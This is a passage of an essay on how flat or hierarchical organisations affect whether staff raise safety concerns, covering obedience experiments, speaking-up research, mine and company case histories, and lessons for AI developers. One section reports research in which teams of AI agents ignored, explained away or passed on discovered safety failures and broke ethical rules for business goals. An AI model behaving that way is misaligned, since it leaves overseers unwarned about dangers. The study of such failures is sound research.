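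Milgram then added two more teachers, both actors, who refused to continue. The experimenter urged the volunteer to go on without them, and only 4 of 40 volunteers gave the maximum shock. Milgram (1965) called his paper on this version *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*.

Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, returned to the archived data sheets and analysed 21 of the versions together. Some of the less famous ones bear more directly on flat structures than the standard one does:

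| Version | Went to the maximum |
|---|---|
| Standard | 25 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refused | 4 of 40 |
| Another teacher worked the switches | 37 of 40 |
| Experimenter gave instructions, then left | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter left a fellow teacher in charge | 11 of 20 |
| Two experimenters disagreed | 4 of 20 |
| Volunteer chose the voltage alone | 1 of 40 |
| Three teachers bid, and the lowest bid counted | 7 of 40 |

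The share of volunteers who obeyed fell to under a quarter when the experimenter left the room, which supports the idea that people refuse more easily with less supervision. But more than half went to the maximum under a fellow participant whom the experimenter had put in charge. If a company abolishes managers but lets the founder give favourites informal authority, its employees may be more obedient than the organisation chart suggests.

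The version with bids comes close to giving everyone a veto. The two actors bid first and always went higher, but the volunteer could keep the voltage down without their agreement, and the experimenter gave no order to raise it. Most volunteers used this power at some point. Seven still followed the actors to the highest voltage, compared with one in the version where volunteers chose alone. The difference is only six people, but it is consistent with the worry that people with a formal right to block may not use it when their peers want to go ahead.

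Almost all participants continued to the end when they only read out the questions and someone else worked the switches. Many staff at an AI developer are in a similar position before a release. They prepare the data or run one of the tests, and someone else ships the model.

The exact percentages are open to question. As Haslam and colleagues point out, tape recordings show that the experimenter often departed from the script, and many volunteers seem to have doubted that the shocks were real. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes a method that uses real shocks and no cover story, partly to address such doubt. Obedience was also high in an experiment conducted long after the 1960s. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 people in the standard role pressed all ten switches,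 up to 150 volts.

Another experiment is closer to what could happen in a research company. An experimenter tells a student about a planned study of sensory deprivation, in which people will spend 72 hours cut off from sights and sounds. He says participants in an earlier, shorter study suffered anxiety, depression and hallucinations, and that he stopped some of them from leaving. He admits he is worried but says his career matters more than somebody's safety. He then asks the student to write an enthusiastic message to recruit others, using words such as "exciting" or "superb" and leaving out the dangers.

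*On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) built on an earlier run of this experiment at a Dutch university. In that earlier run, students could also report the study to an ethics committee by ticking a box on a form. Of the 149 students, 77% wrote the message, 14% refused and 9% reported the study. When the researchers described the situation to another 138 students, only 4% thought they would write the message.

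This is a serious problem for any company that surveys its staff on whether they would report a danger. It also weakens the scenario study of the voice bystander effect, since participants may have misjudged what they would do. The difference between knowing alone and knowing with others could still be real, but its size is less certain.

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo then ran six versions of the experiment with 600 students at the University of Palermo, 100 in each. This time they counted only refusals. In the basic version 21% refused, close to the 23% of Dutch students who either refused or reported. The comparison is rough because the two groups came from different countries, but there is little sign that offering a reporting form led many more people to resist.

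The refusal rate rose from a baseline of 21% to 76% when two other students, both actors, objected in the room. When the experimenter only mentioned that the previous student had refused, and a note on the screen repeated it, the rate was 26%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from the baseline. So a memo about a researcher who once stopped a launch may do little to encourage the next person in that position, particularly if they work remotely.

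Some of those who refused hadn't changed their minds about the study. One said they would have written the message if the other two students hadn't opposed it. People also refused out of self-interest, with 59% refusing when writing the message would commit them to a series of long meetings. So an open objection can spread among people who don't share the concern behind it. This helps when the concern is right, but it also makes a large number of objectors weaker evidence of danger.

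Practice in refusing may also help. Of the students who had just turned down a professor's request to give false testimony against a colleague, 42% went on to refuse the experimenter. Students with less authoritarian attitudes were somewhat more likely to refuse, although the groups in the Dutch experiment didn't differ on the personality measures.

People are less likely to mention a problem when their colleagues also know about it, but most will join in once two colleagues object openly. In a flat company where everyone reads the same channel, an alarming result might draw no response at first, then many objections once two or three people have posted. The hard part would be getting those first few to post before the release.

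### Training doctors to object

Hospitals have tried to teach staff to speak up by using simulated operations. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* compares two workshops that gave anaesthetists phrases and techniques for doing so. Both studies tested the anaesthetists in staged scenarios where they could challenge surgeons, nurses and other anaesthetists. Pian-Smith and colleagues found that participants spoke up better after the workshop. A 2016 randomised trial by Raemer and colleagues found no statistically significant change.

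Training alone therefore didn't reliably change behaviour. The positive result is also weaker evidence for training because Pian-Smith and colleagues had told participants that they would get opportunities to practise speaking up. People who expect such opportunities are more likely to speak up, and the researchers had expected even higher scores for that reason. Raemer's trial could have missed a modest effect, so it doesn't prove that training is useless. But an AI developer that only offered its staff a workshop would have little reason to expect more warnings from them.

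Participants in both studies were less likely to speak up to the circulating nurse, who supports the team during an operation. The review suggests that anaesthetists didn't appreciate the nurse's role. Fear of senior people can't easily explain the finding. If the review is right, some concerns go unspoken because people don't see a particular colleague as the right person to tell, and that problem could be worse in a company with loosely defined roles.

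Changing the routine may work better than changing the person. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* reports that scrub technicians, anaesthesia staff and circulating staff said they found it easier to speak up once structured briefings during surgery began. Trainee doctors had reported great ease from the start. But the average scores were already between 5.8 and 6.3 out of 7, and the researchers compared the same hospitals before and after, so something else might have changed in between. Anaesthesia and circulating staff also felt less able to speak up during difficult operations, when a warning may matter most.

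These are reports of how easy speaking felt, and the sensory-deprivation experiment showed that such reports can be far from behaviour. There is little stronger evidence in medicine, where most studies of speaking up are observational (Schmutz, Grande and Sax, 2022, *U Can't Touch This*).

### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can repeatedly reorganise a team of AI agents and compare the results, which they can't easily do with a company. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by running code and using other tools. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on 12 tasks. The teams did better than single agents at the business goals but worse at following ethical rules. Agents working on narrow parts of a problem overlooked the rules for the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to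 correct the others.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, then looked for the cause and a remedy. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient under $1,000. No program could meet both goals on the data provided, so the agents had to choose which to favour. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught among 100 test patients.

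The researchers gave the job either to a single agent or to a team of nine copies of the same model. In the standard team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another directly. The researchers varied the team's instructions and communication, and repeated most combinations about 30 times on each of five of Anthropic's Claude models. In a second task, building a news recommender, a limit on misinformation conflicted with a target for views.

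The table gives the average improvement over the standard team, in percentage points of the safety score:

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The document, which the project manager wrote before dividing up the work, specified what safety required. On the sepsis task, adding the safety lead alone was enough on average to match a single agent. On the news task, the safety lead alone had almost no effect, and only the safety lead and the document together closed most of the gap.

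The results behind these averages also varied widely between models. On the sepsis task, the standard team scored 59 points below a single agent when both used Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, but only about 1 point below with Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Group chat added 54 points for Mythos Preview on the sepsis task but slightly lowered the score for Opus 4.6.

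Several obvious remedies failed to close the sepsis gap reliably. The researchers had agents review one another's work, in some versions with explicit instructions to look for safety problems. In another version they told every programmer to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system, which resembles what flat companies often ask of their staff. They also tried an ordinary hierarchical rule requiring programmers to escalate any safety concern to the project manager. Giving one team member the job and the power to make repairs worked better than either sharing responsibility or escalating concerns to the manager.

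To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts. Agents in the standard sepsis team were less likely to test the complete program, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Once the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempts at repair, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4.

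This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility on that task, though the researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random, so they can't be sure the behaviours caused the difference. On the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap. The safety document barely affected testing or discovery on either task. It seems to have worked by making agents more cautious in their own part of the program. The sepsis score also strongly rewards caution, because a program that treated every patient would get full marks despite exceeding the budget.

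A third set of tasks included a direct comparison of flat and hierarchical teams. Agents wrote consulting proposals for clients whose requests ranged from harmless to plainly unethical, such as evading sanctions. One team had eleven agents without ranks, and the other had a partner who delegated through four managers. An AI judge rated how ethical the proposals were on a seven-point scale. With Opus 4.7 and instructions that put business first, the flat team scored 0.81 below a single agent and the hierarchical team 0.95 below. The order reversed when the researchers used only the four scenarios with complete data, with the flat team 0.68 below and the hierarchical team 0.51 below. These results give little reason to prefer either structure. With the older Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead who had authority over the team but stood outside the chain of delegation raised the team's score above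 the single agent's.

AI agents are only an analogy for human staff. They have no careers to protect and no friends on the team, and developers train them to follow instructions closely, so they may keep to their assigned part of the work simply because they were told to. All the agents in a team were also copies of one model, so they probably shared more blind spots than human colleagues do. Still, the agents' results show that warnings can disappear simply because of how a team divides its work, even when nobody has anything to fear.

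The results apply much more directly where agents do a large part of a developer's own work. If a team of agents builds a safety test and one of them notices that the test misses dangerous answers, it may treat the fault as another agent's problem. No human then receives a warning, however good the company's escalation rules are. Naming a safety lead among the agents is easy to try because it only requires changing their instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so a developer using other models would need to check that the remedy works on those too.

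### Bringing the results to work

The experiments with people were short, and the participants had little to lose. The students in Palermo received €4 for a session of about 40 minutes and owed the experimenter nothing afterwards, yet four in five did as he asked. An engineer whose livelihood depends on the company has more reason to comply, which suggests that the experiments may underestimate how often people stay silent at work. But unlike the students, an engineer knows the subject, has time to think and can talk to a trusted colleague before deciding.

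Most participants were also strangers, working in a structure that someone else had set up an hour earlier. Milgram could put a fellow volunteer in charge for an afternoon, but he couldn't reproduce the authority of someone whose judgement has been right for five years. In a company without formal ranks, much of the pressure to agree probably comes from that kind of reputation, which takes months or years to build.

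## What statistical studies of working teams show

People who have worked together for years know whose judgement has been good and what happened to the last person who objected. Researchers can rarely reorganise such teams to see what changes, so they look for patterns across existing ones. Most of these studies measure how well teams perform, and the largest also counts deaths.

### Climbers in the Himalayas

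Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky (2015), in *Hierarchical cultural values predict success and mortality in high-stakes teams*, analysed the records of 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 Himalayan expeditions. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical values, where people more readily accept that those of higher rank should direct the rest, got more climbers to the summit but also had more climbers die.

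Anicich and colleagues favour the explanation that deference to rank has two effects. A group that follows its leader coordinates better, which helps when the weather allows only a few hours for an ascent. But its junior members may say nothing when they see a danger the leader has missed. Expert climbers from 27 countries also expected a hierarchical culture to improve coordination in a climbing team but reduce psychological safety and information sharing.

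These were expectations, and people can be badly wrong about how they and others will behave. The comparison with solo climbers is better evidence. If people from hierarchical countries were simply bolder, those who climbed alone should also have reached the summit more often and died more often. Anicich and colleagues found neither pattern among solo expeditions, which suggests that something about the group was responsible. This evidence is weaker if few people climbed alone, since a small sample can hide a real effect. The results for groups also held after the researchers adjusted for environmental conditions, attitudes to risk, other cultural values, and features of the expedition and the country.

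Roberto (2015) objects to counting a summit as a success, because many climbers die on the way down and the real achievement is getting back safely. This also suggests another explanation for the deaths, which is that a team that gets more people to the top exposes more of them to a dangerous descent, and might lose more even if everyone spoke freely. The records can't settle this, because they show who reached the summit and who died but not who noticed a problem and kept quiet.

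The measure of hierarchy is also indirect. It is based on the climbers' home countries, and nobody measured how each expedition was organised. By this method, OpenAI would get the same score as the US Marine Corps. Because the scores cover only 56 countries, there is much less independent variation than 5,104 expeditions would suggest. Any unmeasured national difference that affects groups but not solo climbers could also produce the same pattern.

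The study also cannot show how tall organisations compare with flat ones, because an average expedition had six climbers, which leaves little room for layers of management. Expeditions probably differed in how far climbers deferred to the leader. If so, the result is as much a warning for a flat company with a revered founder as for one with five layers of management, since staff could defer to the founder as climbers do to an expedition leader.

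INSEAD, the business school that publicised the study, recommended keeping the coordination that a hierarchy brings while making sure junior people can speak. It gave the example of surgical teams that put nurses in charge of the safety checklist. Swaab added that leaders should set clear norms for constructive discussion, because hierarchical values are hard to change once a group has adopted them. The advice is sensible, but the climbing records don't show whether it works.

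### Rank and performance in 54 studies

In *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness*, Greer, de Jong and colleagues combined 54 studies covering 13,914 teams. Teams with more hierarchy performed slightly worse, with an average correlation of −0.08 between hierarchy and performance. The correlation between hierarchy and viability, a team's capacity to keep working together, was −0.11.

These effects are very small. Suppose we split the teams into a more hierarchical half and a less hierarchical half. If hierarchy and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.08 means that about 47% of the more hierarchical teams perform better than the median team, compared with 53% of the less hierarchical teams. That difference is too small to justify reorganising a company.

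The conditions under which hierarchy does more harm are more informative than its average effect. Greer and colleagues trace the harm to conflict, and find that hierarchy is more negatively related to performance when team membership is unstable, when members have different skills, or when people can move up or down the ranking. Frontier developers often meet all three conditions, since researchers move between projects, specialists depend on work they can't fully judge, and one good result can greatly raise someone's standing. A company that abolishes job titles may end up with an informal ranking that is easier to fight over than the formal one.

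Greer and colleagues combined studies of teams and found no support for their prediction that hierarchy helps by improving coordination. The results were generally unfavorable to hierarchy, but it was more beneficial when tasks were ambiguous. Deciding whether a strange test result should delay a release is an ambiguous task, so hierarchy may help at that step even if it does harm elsewhere.

The evidence about these conditions is less secure than the evidence for the average, because a published correction changed some of the estimates. Greer and colleagues had misclassified one study as measuring acyclicity, which is whether authority runs in one direction without loops, when it measured steepness, which is how large the differences in rank are. In an acyclic team, if Ana can overrule Ben and Ben can overrule Carla, Carla can't overrule Ana. The correction left only one study of acyclicity.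 This gap matters for escalation because a tester with a warning needs to know whose decision is final, and a team can make that clear without very large differences in rank.

Another meta-analysis offers some support for flatter teams. *A Meta-Analysis of Different Forms of Shared Leadership-Team Performance Relations* combined 50 results from 3,198 teams and found that teams performed better when members shared leadership. The relationship was stronger in studies that mapped who led whom than in those that asked members for an overall impression. But teams can share leadership and still have a manager, so the result doesn't show that they do better without one.

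Neither meta-analysis examined whether teams stop dangerous work. This matters because the same expeditions in the Himalayan records did better on one measure and worse on the other. Similarly, an AI developer whose flat teams produced better models could still be slower to halt a bad one.

### Structure without a boss

A team without a manager can still be highly structured. In *Structure and learning in self-managed teams*, Bunderson and Boumgarden (2010) studied production teams and measured three kinds of structure: how specialised the members' roles were, how much the team had written down, and how clearly it ranked its members. More structured teams had greater psychological safety, shared more information, had less conflict and learned more.

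One plausible reason for this finding is that a defined role gives someone permission to criticise, even though people usually blame bureaucracy for keeping staff quiet. If checking the welds is your job, pointing out a bad weld isn't a personal attack on the colleague who made it. The finding is compatible with the slightly negative average in Greer and colleagues' work, because a team can have very clear roles without large differences in power.

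But Bunderson and Boumgarden's argument concerns teams with stable tasks. A production team's written roles will probably still fit several months later, whereas an AI research team may be working on a different problem by then.

*The Structural Context of Team Learning* covers self-managed research and development teams in the pharmaceutical industry, a closer match to AI developers. Teams with more structure of their own also learned more here, both from their members and from outsiders, and psychological safety helped explain the link. Teams learned less where more structure was imposed across the whole organisation, apparently because it restricted their freedom to decide how to work.

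Drawing on the study, co-author Henrik Bresman argues in INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, that if top management imposes one structure on a hundred teams in a fast-moving field, that structure is unlikely to be ideal for any of them. He would let teams more or less make their own rules, within a clear strategic direction.

That seems right for how a team divides up its testing or reviews its members' work, but it is much less convincing for releases. A safety framework restricts teams' freedom on purpose, and a company that let a hundred teams each write their own release rule would be about as safe as its most lenient team. The pharmaceutical study measured learning, and a rule that slows learning may still be worth having if it prevents a disaster.

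Self-managing teams also have to check their own work, and trust can make them less likely to do so. In a 2004 study of 71 self-managing student teams, Claus Langfred found that teams with high trust performed worse when individual members had a lot of autonomy, but not when they had little. He argues that people who trust one another are reluctant to monitor one another. This matters little if they work side by side, but if each works alone, nobody may see a mistake until it is too late to fix.

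WashU's *Too much of a good thing* reports that the students filled out questionnaires about their teammates at the end of four months. Their answers may have reflected how the project had gone, but that would probably have hidden the effect, since success usually makes people trust each other more. A more serious limitation is that the students were taking a course and would never have to live with a faulty product.

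Langfred told WashU that all teams need "at least some level of monitoring". DeepSeek's founder and the former OpenAI engineer both describe something close to high trust and high autonomy. In such a workplace, a request to rerun a colleague's safety test could seem insulting. If every important test routinely gets a second check, nobody has to decide whether a particular colleague's work needs one.

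Self-managing teams may also have more trouble than conventionally led teams when their members have different goals, according to a study described by the Smith School of Business. Some people mainly want to learn from a task, while others want to demonstrate their competence, and mixing the two could undermine a self-managing team. An unexpected safety result might bring out this difference if one researcher wants to investigate it and another sees it as an embarrassing fault in work they have already presented as finished.

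### Who hears the concern

A team may talk freely about problems without solving them. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) tested whether it matters whom employees speak to. It surveyed 801 employees and managers in 93 branches of nine North American credit unions, which are customer-owned banks. Each branch had one manager and 5 to 15 employees. Staff marked which colleagues and managers they approached with ideas for improving the business. About a year later, senior executives rated each branch's performance.

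The table converts the results to a common scale. Each figure is the difference in a branch's rating, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more of one kind of speaking up. The figures control for the other kinds and for features such as branch size and staff satisfaction.

| Who spoke to whom | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
| Branch staff to their own manager | +0.4 |
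| Staff from other branches to that manager | +0.4 |
| Branch staff widely to one another | −0.2 |
| Branch staff mainly to one or two colleagues | −0.3 |
| Branch staff to managers elsewhere | No clear difference |

Detert and colleagues argue that managers can act on a problem, while coworkers usually can't. Talking to coworkers therefore takes up time and may spread frustration. The worst pattern in the table is staff taking their ideas to a popular coworker who has no more authority than they do.

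The number of people who spoke to the manager at least occasionally mattered, but the total amount of speaking up had no clear relationship with performance. The differences in the table also disappeared when the researchers counted only people who spoke up very often. For a safety lead at an AI developer, this would mean that hearing occasionally from eight people is better than hearing constantly from two.

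Some of the results are fragile. Before any adjustment, branches where colleagues talked widely to one another did only slightly worse, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The benefit of speaking to one's own manager became uncertain once the researchers adjusted for friendships and requests for advice. They also adjusted for how good the manager had been, but not for how well the branch had been doing, so the apparent benefit may arise because staff bring more ideas to the manager of a branch that is already successful.

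A later study by Burris, McClean, Detert and one other colleague, *The Agency to Implement Voice* (2022), deals with that last problem. It followed 227 telephone sales staff at a US insurance company and used the company's own performance scores, adjusting for each person's score in the previous three months. The average score was 232, with a standard deviation of 42. Staff who spoke up more to their manager later scored higher, by about 6 points for each standard deviation of speaking up, and those who spoke up more to colleagues scored lower by about the same amount.

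The results also depended on who the listener was. Speaking up to a manager was associated with better performance only if other managers rated that manager as competent. Speaking up to less competent colleagues was associated with worse performance, while speaking up to more competent ones had no clear association with performance. Burris and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a colleague's competence can make up for a lack of formal power. However, chance could easily explain the difference between the estimates for the two groups of colleagues.

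Both studies covered ideas for improvement, such as attracting more customers or changing a sales script. Reporting that a model helps with bioweapons is quite different, and the right response may hurt performance for months.

### Greve's case against firms without managers

The organisation scholar Henrich Greve drew a broader conclusion from the credit unions. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Tell Your Boss About the Problem, if You Have One*, Greve discussed small technology firms that avoid appointing managers and leave staff to coordinate among themselves. If raising concerns with managers helps and raising them with peers hurts, a firm without managers leaves "no place above for the voice to go". Greve called this the worst possible way to organise a firm that wants to improve by listening to its employees, and also cited research in the computer games industry that found middle managers matter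 most to a company's success.

This inference goes well beyond the evidence, because all 93 branches had a manager. The study compared managers who heard from many people with managers who heard from few. Speaking to colleagues was ineffective in those branches at least partly because colleagues lacked the manager's authority. If a company gives that authority to staff instead, a colleague may be the right person to tell. Detert and colleagues' definition of voice also excludes settings where a team of equally powerful members makes the decisions.

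Their interviews and questionnaires suggest the same thing. Before the credit-union study, they asked 117 professionals and managers in many industries to describe times when they had spoken up. The speaker thought the listener could make the decision or provide the resources in half of the cases involving a boss and 21% of those involving a colleague. One person had suggested an improvement to a colleague because that colleague was responsible for the process and could change it. Written roles and agreements at Zappos and Morning Star are supposed to make it normal for colleagues to have that responsibility and power.

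Burris and colleagues' second study tracked what happened to individual ideas. Competent managers helped get an idea implemented by providing resources, while competent colleagues helped because they felt able to act on it themselves. This suggests that concerns raised with colleagues instead of managers don't always go unaddressed.

Telling employees to send complaints up and never sideways could also weaken the complaints that reach the top. Among the cases where Detert and colleagues could tell who heard first, 46% of those that went to the boss had already gone to someone else, usually a colleague. People wanted to know whether they were right and how to present their concern. An engineer with an alarming result would be sensible to ask someone to check it before announcing it to the company. The danger is that neither of them then tells anyone able to act.

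Greve's argument applies best to companies that have removed managers' authority without giving it to anyone else. Valve, with its general permission to ship, is the clearest example so far. The argument fits DeepSeek less well because Liang Wenfeng can act on what he hears. However, a single founder can listen to only so many people.

Employees without an immediate boss are still influenced by leaders above them. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* draws on 89 interviews in manufacturing and research units of a high-tech multinational. Leaders at many levels, from supervisors to senior managers, affected how employees viewed speaking up, some of them indirectly. In a company with no middle managers, the few leaders at the top may therefore matter more, because there is no sympathetic supervisor to offset a bad impression of the chief executive.

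These findings don't rule out a narrower version of Greve's claim, that concerns go unaddressed when nobody who hears them has the right to act. A company with any structure can check for this by taking its last twenty safety concerns and finding out who heard each one first, and whether that person could have stopped the work or knew who could. If the answer is usually no, the company could add a manager or give the people who hear concerns the authority to stop work, which would work even in a team of equals. Someone would still have to pay for the delay and any repairs, though, and Detert and colleagues note that even teams that share leadership sometimes need resources or intervention from above.

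### How many cases it would take

Disasters are too rare for most of these methods. Suppose 1% of projects end in disaster under one structure and 2% under another. Researchers would need about 2,300 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The Himalayan records are on that scale, but the sample of 93 credit-union branches is not. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so researchers will not be able to establish which structure prevents AI disasters by counting them.

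Performance ratings can't show how well a team escalates safety concerns, because they may count a successful warning as a failure. If a tester persuades the company to delay a dangerous model, the team misses its target and the harm never happens. In a study of team performance, that team would look worse than one that released a dangerous model on time and happened to cause no harm.

Even with enough cases, correlation leaves the causes uncertain. Teams with clear roles may be safer because the roles help, or because careful people tend to both write down their roles and speak up. Adjusting for known differences only reduces this problem. The studies can rule out some simple claims, such as that structure always silences people, but they can't predict how much safer a particular company would become if it reorganised.

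Concerns are much more common than disasters, so a developer could learn a lot by recording, for example, when someone raises a concern, who hears it and how long a decision takes. Suppose half of all concerns currently get a decision within a week, and naming a responsible person for each project would raise that to 65%. About 170 concerns under each arrangement would be enough to detect the improvement. If the company chose at random which projects got a named person first, it could also attribute the improvement to that change.

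## Case histories of self-managing firms

From late 1973, crews in one section of the Rushton coal mine in Pennsylvania ran their own production while two other sections kept their usual bosses. Outside evaluators compared the sections' accidents, violations and inspection results for about three years. No AI developer has tried a similar comparison. Most histories of self-managing firms don't include one either, but they do show what happened to particular warnings and complaints.

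### The Rushton coal mine

*Quality of Work Projects in the 1980's* (Goodman, 1980) reports that the presidents of the mine and of the United Mine Workers of America agreed to jointly sponsor the experiment. Peters's *Review of Recent Research on Organizational and Behavioral Factors*, a survey of mine-safety studies for the US Bureau of Mines, says the experimental section, called South, had 27 volunteers, nine to a shift. The company trained them all to do every job in the crew and taught them enough state and federal law to recognise a safety violation. It also paid them all the top rate, which cost at most $324 a week more than in other sections, or $12 a miner.

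The crews took over daily production and directed their own work. The foremen kept responsibility for safety, which became their main job once they were no longer responsible for production. Foremen elsewhere in the mine still had to balance safety and production. Each self-managing crew therefore had someone who could insist on a repair without missing a production target of their own, an unusual arrangement in any kind of company.

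In the first year, federal safety violations fell by 7% in the South section and rose by 121% and 250% in the other two. Inspectors closed all three sections more often than before, but the increase was smallest in South. State inspectors also found fewer violations there than in the other sections. Most of these differences then faded. The sections had similar numbers of state violations after the first year, and closures fell to almost zero throughout the mine. Inspectors still rated South highest overall, though another section had almost caught up by late 1976.

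The accident figures were inconclusive because South had very few accidents even before the experiment. Goodman, who led the independent evaluation, still concluded that the miners had adopted practices that would prevent accidents. Managers with little enthusiasm for the experiment agreed that safety had improved. The research team that designed the experiment, led by the social scientist Eric Trist, judged the results more favourably than Goodman did.

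It is much less clear that self-management caused the improvement. Peters lists worker autonomy among the factors associated with safer mines but warns that how much it contributed at Rushton is unknown. The South miners also had more safety training and regular feedback on their safety record, and their foremen no longer had to worry about output. Any of these could explain the result. The miners were also volunteers, and if the most careful ones volunteered, their departure from the other sections could by itself have widened the gap in violations.

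The mine's president and many miners wanted to extend the arrangement to the whole mine, but in August 1975 the union members voted it down by 79 to 75. One suggested reason is that miners outside the section envied the freedom, flexibility and higher pay of those inside it. By the end of 1977 nothing remained of the experiment. An AI developer that gave one team special rights to halt work might cause the same resentment, even if the rights worked well.

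Larger studies of mines give some support to both explanations of Rushton's record. Sanders, whose work Peters reviews, collected data from 22 mines at two points in time and found that injuries tended to decrease where miners had more say in decisions. DeMichiei and colleagues compared 40 mines and found that foremen at mines with many accidents had less freedom to make decisions. But at five of the high-accident mines, the superintendent took no direct part in the safety programme. The safety staff who ran it had no authority to make crews follow standard procedures, and giving miners more freedom would not have solved that problem.

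Being small and informal doesn't seem to make a mine safer either. Between 1978 and 1980, US underground coal mines with 50 or fewer employees had nearly three times the fatality rate of those with more than 250. Small mines presumably have fewer layers of management, but they may also have older equipment and less money for training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of structure alone.

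### Gore's waterline

W. L. Gore, the maker of Gore-Tex fabric, has had few conventional bosses since Bill and Vieve Gore founded it in 1958, though it has a chief executive and division heads. Employees, called associates, have sponsors who advise them, and people become leaders largely by attracting colleagues to their projects. The company's best-known rule compares it to a ship. Associates may take risks that could at worst make a hole above the waterline, but they must consult others before taking one that could make a hole below it and sink the company.

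This rule avoids holding up every small experiment because a few are dangerous. It also bases how much freedom someone has on the worst possible outcome, as the formal models recommend when some mistakes are irreversible. Under it, a researcher could try a new training method without permission but would have to consult others before releasing a model's weights.

However, the person taking the risk also judges which side of the waterline it falls on. Suppose employees recognise 90% of the bad decisions that could sink the firm, and consultation prevents 90% of those. The rule then stops 81% of all such decisions. Even perfect consultation would raise this only to 90%, because nobody consults about a danger they have failed to notice. Someone who is overconfident about a project will probably also underestimate its worst outcome, so an AI developer would do better to have other people decide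 in advance which risks require consultation.

A duty to consult is also weaker than a veto. As Gore usually states the rule, it doesn't require an employee to follow colleagues' advice, even if three of them oppose a release. In practice few employees would ignore them, and a veto may be unnecessary in a company where reputation matters so much. But concern for reputation gives less protection when an employee is so highly regarded that colleagues hesitate to disagree.

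The waterline rule protects the company, but a decision may do the most harm to people outside it. In December 2024 the state of Maryland sued Gore, alleging that its plants had polluted air and water with PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, and that it had known of the dangers for years. Gore said it was surprised by the lawsuit because it had been working with state regulators. The allegations don't show how anyone at Gore applied the rule, but they illustrate that a risk can be serious for neighbours long before it threatens the firm. At an AI developer, the rule would have to cover harm to outsiders explicitly.

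### Morning Star's disputes

Gary Hamel's *First, Let's Fire All the Managers* (2011) describes how Morning Star, a tomato processor whose employees negotiate written contracts with one another, settles disputes. An employee who thinks a colleague has broken an agreement must first raise it with that colleague in private. If they can't settle it, they bring in a mediator they both trust. If either still objects, a panel of about six colleagues hears the case. If the panel can't settle it, the company's president, Chris Rufer, listens to both sides and makes a binding decision.

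The procedure guarantees an answer because either side can take a dispute to the next step, so two equals with opposite views of a safety test can't keep disagreeing until the release date. That partly answers Greve's complaint that a firm without managers has no route for escalating a concern, but it does so by letting one person, Rufer, overrule everybody else. Hamel reported that disputes rarely reached him, though people may well settle earlier because they know how he is likely to decide.

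The first step would not suit many reports of wrongdoing. Someone who suspects a colleague of falsifying results would have to tell that colleague first, giving them time to hide the evidence or turn others against the accuser. The step works better for honest disagreements and broken promises, which are probably far more common than wrongdoing in a tomato factory.

A series of meetings also takes time, and the work continues unless another rule stops it. If a release were two days away, an engineer would need the right to suspend the release until the last step was complete. A danger that appears between yearly contract renegotiations may also not fall under anyone's contract, so there may be no colleague to accuse of breaking one.

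### Falsified tests at Shady Point

The power company AES had been promoting its shared values for some time when nine technicians conspired to falsify water tests that its new plant in Shady Point, Oklahoma, reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency and the state. According to CBN, which dates the affair to June 1992, no employee had mentioned anything wrong in two confidential and anonymous surveys that AES had conducted about its values.

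AES organised its plants around teams that made many of their own decisions, a system it called the honeycomb. Its founders, Roger Sant and Dennis Bakke, believed that people close to a problem could usually solve it best. Technicians who had falsified samples said they did so because they feared losing their jobs. This explanation baffled the founders, who issued an open letter defending the company's record on the matter.

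If the technicians were telling the truth, removing bosses had not ended their fear of bad news. Even without a manager threatening them, staff can worry that a poor result will harm the plant or make them look incompetent to the team. But the technicians may have invented the fear as an excuse. Either way, the company's values campaign had not persuaded the nine of them that honesty was safer.

Neither survey revealed the falsification, which suggests that the nine were protecting one another. If all nine had answered both surveys while the falsification was going on, each with an independent 10% chance of mentioning it each time, the chance of at least one mention would have been 85%. People who share a secret don't decide independently, and a survey about values may not have asked about test results. But anonymity alone was evidently not enough, since a truthful answer would still have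 exposed the respondent's colleagues and perhaps the respondent.

The affair started an argument about AES's whole management system. In *AES Honeycomb*, a Harvard Business School case by Lynn Sharp Paine, students decide whether the founders should change their approach to management after learning of the misconduct. Bakke later wrote in *Joy at Work* that advisers had pressed for a return to ordinary supervision. He decentralised further instead. Christianity Today describes AES under Bakke, when it had grown to 40,000 people, as having no management class or human resources department and leaving about 99% of decisions to employees.

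Both sides had a point. The scandal shows that a team can hide a problem from everyone outside it when the team also controls the evidence. But one case can't show that self-management makes fraud more common, since technicians in conventional plants also falsify results, sometimes because a manager wants them to. Checks by outsiders address this problem much more directly than a values survey. If someone outside the team secretly retested a random 5% of samples, a team that falsified 50 samples would have a 92% chance of having at least one retested. An AI developer could do the same with safety tests run by the team that built the model.

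### A complaint at GitHub

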